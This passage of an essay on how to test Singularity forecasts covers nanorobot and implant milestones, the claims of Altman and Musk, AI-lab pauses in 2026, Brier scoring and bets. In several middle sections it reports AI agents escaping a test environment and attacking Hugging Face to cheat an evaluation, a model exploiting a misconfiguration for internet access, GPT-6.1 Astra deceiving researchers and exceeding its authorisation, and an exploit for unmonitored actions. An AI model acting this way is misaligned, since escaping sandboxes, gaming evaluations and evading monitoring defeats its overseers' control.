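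Progress since then has been real but very slow. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled the company's name by moving 35 xenon atoms with the tip of a microscope. In 2017 chemists in Manchester made a molecule with an arm that could be set to build any one of four slightly different products. Neither device can make a useful object, let alone a copy of itself.

### How much would each result change the 2045 date?

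The table shows how five results by 2036 would change the estimate of an observer who gives Kurzweil's merger a 10% chance of happening by 2045. The chances in each pair are rough guesses, like those for the earlier signs. The first applies if the merger will happen by 2045, and the second if it won't.

| Result by 2036 | Chance if the merger comes by 2045 / if it doesn't | Merger by 2045 if the result appears | If it does not |
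|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in human capillaries exchange signals with neurons | 60% / 3% | 69% | 4% |
| Implants make healthy people better at thinking | 70% / 10% | 44% | 4% |
| A molecular assembler builds a working copy of itself | 20% / 1% | 69% | 8% |
| Death rates fall by 10% a year for several years | 30% / 5% | 40% | 8% |
| A simulated mouse remembers what the real one learned | 30% / 10% | 25% | 8% |

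Nanorobots come first because Kurzweil's plan depends on them and he expects them before 2040. Useful implants for healthy people come second. They could show that people can merge with computers without robots in their capillaries, and their absence would damage his forecast nearly as much as the absence of nanorobots. A molecular assembler would be a major advance, but its absence in 2036 would mean little, since few people expect one so soon. Longevity escape velocity would be strong evidence that medicine was advancing as fast as Kurzweil says, but people could live much longer without ever connecting their brains to a computer. Brain emulation comes last because a merger adds to a living brain and doesn't need a copy of it.

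### Could superhuman AI deliver everything at once?

Believers can answer that slow progress now doesn't matter. In their view, if AI passes human level around 2029 and keeps improving, it could do the work of millions of scientists, and the robots, implants and treatments would all arrive in the last few years before 2045. MIT reports that Kurzweil expects simulated "digital trials" to replace trials on people, which would remove one of the slowest steps in medical research.

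This may be true, but it makes the first row of the table a much weaker test. If the robots would probably come only after 2036, the chance of seeing them by then falls from 60% to perhaps 10%, even if the merger happens on time. Their absence would then lower the observer's estimate from 10% only to 9%, and their appearance would raise it only to 27%, because she would no longer have a particular reason to expect them so early. The other rows weaken in the same way. Anyone who gives this answer has to look for early evidence in AI itself, and can't also count each new brain implant as a sign that the merger is on schedule. Kurzweil can't use this answer to excuse a failure in 2032 either, since he already had fast AI in mind when he gave that date.

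AI also can't speed up every step equally. It might cut design time from years to weeks, but human bodies would still heal, reject implants and age at their usual speed. Showing that a treatment is safe for five years takes five years of testing on people, unless regulators accept a simulation. Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first human patient, and nearly three more to get permission for a pivotal trial. If nanorobots took as long, and needed a pivotal trial by 2040 to reach the public by 2045, a company would have to start serious work by about 2029.

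Researchers can test whether digital trials work well before then. They could publish a simulation's predictions for a hundred drug trials, including side effects, before the real results came in, and then count how many it got right. If simulations were as reliable as real trials by 2031, a late rush of medical inventions would be much more believable. If they still missed common side effects, researchers would have to keep testing brain robots on people, which would leave very little time before 2045.

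## What could leave the question open in 2036?

Even if researchers ran every test described so far, people could still disagree in 2036 about whether the Singularity had happened. Some AI industry leaders already say it has. Companies have also begun to deliberately delay new models, and they keep much of the best evidence to themselves. Forecasters can't prevent any of this, but they can write predictions that will still prove clearly right or wrong.

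### "We are in the Singularity"

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected the change to come "bit by bit" and called the use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Any exponential curve looks like that from every point on it, so if he is right, nobody will ever be able to identify the moment when the Singularity arrived.

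Altman wrote that the 2030s might not be "wildly different" in the most important ways, but would probably be wildly different in other very important ways. It is hard to imagine a decade that would contradict both statements. He also made some predictions that people can check, such as robots that do real-world tasks in 2027.

By July 2026 Altman was more definite, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). OpenAI agents had recently broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about the attack and other recent advances.

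Musk had already declared that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year, after predicting AGI by 2025 and then moving the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). At the end of January he described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). People may have written some of Moltbook's most sensational posts, or told their bots what to write. Musk added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. If energy use grows by 2% a year, it will take about 500 years to reach a billionth, so by that measure the early stages could last for centuries.

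Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that the people who say we have reached it haven't defined the term. He tries several definitions and finds that AI meets none of them. For example, people can still switch the machines off, and nobody has merged with one. His bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage lists ten things that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his own count current systems can do at most two. He also points to companies that are hiring again after cutting staff because of AI, but this evidence is weaker because the same thing would happen if one laboratory had a superhuman machine that nobody else could use.

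Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity the AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a task people gave them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson is right about the incident, but his definition adds a condition, since a machine could surpass every human being and still follow human instructions.

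### Vinge's standard and Sterling's joke

Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity, so he would presumably have asked Altman which machine had it. Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so by his own account the takeoff started before superhuman intellect existed. He also called ChatGPT "more powerful than any human who has ever lived", on the grounds that hundreds of millions of people rely on it, but something can be powerful in that sense without superhuman intellect, as an electricity grid is.

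In a message that Hanson posted to the Extropians list in 1998, Vinge remarked that discussions of his idea usually "spread out to things quite different". He agreed that year that even nanotechnology would not bring a Singularity without superintelligence, because design problems would become too complex and progress would level off. In 2007, he wrote that events after the Singularity were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and nothing so far has been nearly that hard to understand.

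Altman has one good defence of his claim that a takeoff has started. Vinge allowed that people might argue about when a soft takeoff began, so a historian could one day date it to 2025. But that date would be right only if superhuman minds eventually appeared. The claim is therefore partly a forecast, and it will be wrong if progress levels off in 2030 before they appear.

Vinge had written that without superhumanity, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a 2004 talk to the Long Now Foundation, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling said this sounded like a great description of the current era, according to the foundation's summary. It was almost 2005, the first year in Vinge's range, and the world was still intelligible. Computer networks had accelerated wildly but water networks had not. Sterling blamed the paradox on the word "intelligence", since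 people who don't define their terms can easily "divide by zero" and get infinite speed.

Sterling was joking, but a glut is the outcome people would most easily mistake for a Singularity in 2036. In a glut, cheap AI could be everywhere and many jobs could have changed, while people still set the goals and broadly understood the results. Sterling also guessed that people living after a real Singularity wouldn't feel they were "post" anything and would find most things banal. Altman likewise expects the experience to be "impressive but manageable". If they are right, asking people in 2036 whether their lives feel transformed won't distinguish a glut from a Singularity.

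The simplest remedy is to judge each predicted date by the definition the forecaster was using at the time. Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts would then not count as fulfilled just because Altman or Musk uses "Singularity" differently.

### Possible, built and released

A date for the Singularity can mean when people could first build a superhuman machine or when they actually do. In 2026 the leading companies began to separate the two. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September. The table lists the main delays that followed, up to early December.

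| Delay | What it held up | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models in September | Training and use inside the company | 11 days |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra in late September | A public release planned for October | Until 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Anthropic postpones its next flagship model | Pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities | At least six weeks, from November to January |

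OpenAI paused frontier model training after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents look for other ways out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled the model's release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report that the model had ignored instructions and tried to deceive researchers during internal tests. OpenAI wanted it to be better at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Someone who dated AI progress by public releases would see only a gap between GPT-6 and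 GPT-6.2.

Anthropic has delayed pre-training a new model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security work fell behind. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the model's abilities to safety and security. Smaller research projects continued.

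The pauses of 2026 don't move the Singularity's date by much. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a complete six-week stop would leave it about 21% shorter than it would otherwise have been. Even if OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's six weeks had halted the whole industry one after the other, they would have delayed progress by 53 days, which is too short to explain a one-year miss in Kurzweil's 2029 prediction.

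Future delays could matter much more. A fuller Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes the laws Amodei wants. A company would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones, and a regulator could make the wait much longer. With a 90-day wait, AI could design its own successor at most about four times a year, however clever it became, but Good's explosion needs the time between successors to keep getting shorter.

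Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limit as safety methods improved. If such a limit held, Vinge's Singularity could become possible in the 2030s and still not happen by 2045.

That would count against Vinge, because his forecast did not depend on people cooperating. He argued in 1993 that progress towards the Singularity would continue even if every government were deadly afraid of it, because automation gives such an advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. Competition has not disappeared. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

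Sterling imagined ways of slowing an approaching Singularity, including a Nobel Prize for scientists who showed restraint. In his harshest version, the technology destroys a few cities and a world government represses the people working on it. He doesn't seem to have considered that the companies building the technology might ask for limits themselves.

The laboratories may have other reasons for asking for a slowdown. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that it suits them because each stronger model costs so much more than the last. A company whose new model had disappointed its engineers could also present the delay as a safety measure. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but outsiders would struggle to tell. A delay required by law would be easier to account for, because its start, end and scope would be public.

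### The full-speed excuse

Delays also give forecasters a way to avoid being wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will outperform the best human researchers by the end of 2031 "if nobody slows it down", and there is a 90% chance that somebody will slow it down a little. The condition then holds only 10% of the time, and the forecast fails in a fifth of those cases, or 2% of the time overall. Without the condition, an 80% forecast would fail 20% of the time.

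The condition excuses her if her prediction fails, but if AI outperforms the researchers in 2031 despite several pauses, she will surely claim that she was right, with some justification.

She could fix this by defining in advance what counts as a delay. For example, she might count only a stop of at least 90 days, by law or public agreement, that covered every company with a leading model. The deadline would then move back by the length of the stop, and the forecast would still either come true or fail by the new date. No delay so far in 2026 would qualify.

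She should also give an unconditional probability. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that such researchers will be possible by 2031, and that people would delay them past that date in a quarter of those cases, her forecast that they will exist by then is 30%. Only the 30% is easy to score, because if people delay them, nobody will find out for certain whether they were possible by 2031.

### What outsiders can't see

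Vinge's Singularity begins when a superhuman mind exists, even if only its makers know about it. A newspaper report made the cancellation of GPT-6.1 public within weeks. A company could keep a much stronger model secret for longer, and outsiders might learn the date it was built only years later.

Even the company may have incomplete records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found an exploit that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

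Published figures don't always agree either. In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Two months later, ABC reported that the company was working twice as quickly as it had the year before, a claim its headline attributed to an unnamed group. The two reports may have measured different things, or the pace may have changed in between. Someone would need access to Anthropic's records to find out.

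OpenAI has offered to publish one measure regularly. It considers perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, the closest thing to a model's IQ. For a text that the model divides into N pieces,

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N)

where P(text) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. A lower figure is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparisons hard. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. If one divides it into 100 pieces, its perplexity is 2⁴, or 16. If the other divides it into 200 pieces, its perplexity is 2², or 4, although it predicted the passage no better.

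Measuring perplexity per letter on a fixed text would remove that problem. But nobody knows what perplexity a superhuman mind would have, so the figure could improve steadily without showing how much further there was to go.

Amodei's proposal for embedded assessors would help more with dating AI progress. The assessors would have the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. They could record when each model first passed an agreed test and publish the dates later without revealing how the model worked.

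### Three forecasts that can fail

Nobody can disprove the claim "the Singularity will come by 2045" before 2046, and even then people could argue about the definition. But someone who believes the claim should consider certain earlier events more likely than a doubter does. It will be clear by 2031 or 2036 whether each of the following examples has happened.

| | Research judgement | Economic growth | Brain implants |
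|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | How often experts who don't know the source prefer AI research proposals to human ones | American output in 2035, after inflation, compared with the highest earlier year | Reasoning scores of healthy adults with an implant, compared with similar adults using the same AI on a laptop |
| Threshold | At least 55% of 400 pairs | At least 10% higher | At least half a standard deviation better, in a randomised trial with at least 100 people |
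| Source | A report by evaluators independent of the AI companies | The US Bureau of Economic Analysis | A trial registered in advance and published in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Date | 31 December 2031 | 31 October 2036 | 31 December 2036 |
| Resolution rule | Unreleased models count; void if nobody runs the test | Use the figure published on that date and ignore later revisions | "No" if nobody has published such a trial |

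The thresholds are judgement calls, but they should rule out luck and known distortions. If human and AI proposals were equally good, the AI ones would win at least 55% of 400 comparisons only about 3% of the time. The growth forecast uses the highest earlier year because growth over a single year can be misleading. In spring 2021, American output was about 12% higher than a year before because the pandemic had shut down much of the economy then.

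If nobody compares research proposals, the first forecast is void, because the lack of a comparison is little evidence of how good the AI proposals are. To make that less likely, the forecaster should arrange for an evaluator to run the test. The implant forecast, by contrast, resolves to "no" if evidence is missing, because on Kurzweil's timetable someone should have managed to test a hundred people by the end of 2036.

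The implant forecast is also the closest to Kurzweil's prediction that people will merge with machines in 2045. The growth forecast is closer to Nordhaus's economic singularity, and Kurzweil's merger could happen on time without an economic boom ten years earlier. Before making any of these forecasts, the parties should name someone to settle disputes, since the wording will probably prove ambiguous in a way nobody expected.

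### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a believer gives the implant forecast a 70% chance and a doubter gives it 10%.

| Result in 2036 | Believer's score | Doubter's score |
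|---|---|---|
| The trial succeeds | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| No such trial, or it fails | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the chance they believe. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second is due to luck, which no forecaster can reduce.

A single result can make the worse forecaster look better by luck. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 60%. If the event happens, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.16, where lower is better. The second forecaster would therefore finish ahead 30% of the time on one forecast, but only about 5% of the time over 20 independent forecasts of the same kind.

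The three forecasts above are too few for a fair comparison, and they aren't independent. All three would become more likely if a very capable AI arrived by 2031, and less likely under a long ban. Anyone who wants to earn a reputation before 2036 for predicting the Singularity's date should also make dozens of smaller forecasts about the next year or two.

### Collecting on a bet

A bet discourages vague language, because the other side will usually insist on clear terms before putting up any money. Kapor and Kurzweil agreed detailed rules for their Turing-test bet. The ten tasks in Marcus's bet are a much better basis for argument than the word "Singularity", although someone other than Marcus should count how many have been completed.

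Bets on explosive economic growth can understate how likely believers think it is, because they win when nearly everyone is richer and the money matters less to them. Suppose a believer gives an explosion a 50% chance and expects it to make him four times as rich, so that an extra dollar would be worth only a quarter as much to him. He breaks even only if he wins $400 for every $100 he risks, and those odds would normally suggest he was only 20% confident.

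He also has to wait. If both sides lock up $1,000 until 2036, each gives up about $480 in earnings, assuming a return of 4% a year after inflation. People with strong opinions about the 2030s may refuse such a bet for that reason alone.

Someone who correctly bets that the world will end can't collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Yudkowsky $100 at once, so that Yudkowsky could use the money before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

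The arrangement works much like a loan from Caplan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year after inflation. Plenty of people who don't expect a catastrophe borrow at higher rates, so we can infer little from Yudkowsky's acceptance about how probable he thinks one is. If Caplan could earn 4% elsewhere, he should accept as long as he thinks the chance of losing his money is below about 17%, including the chance that the world survives and Yudkowsky doesn't pay.

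People could bet on explosive growth in the same way. The doubter would pay the believer now, and the believer would pay back more in 2036 if growth had stayed ordinary. The believer would want the money early so that he could spend it while it was still worth something to him, and he couldn't do that if a third party held it until 2036.
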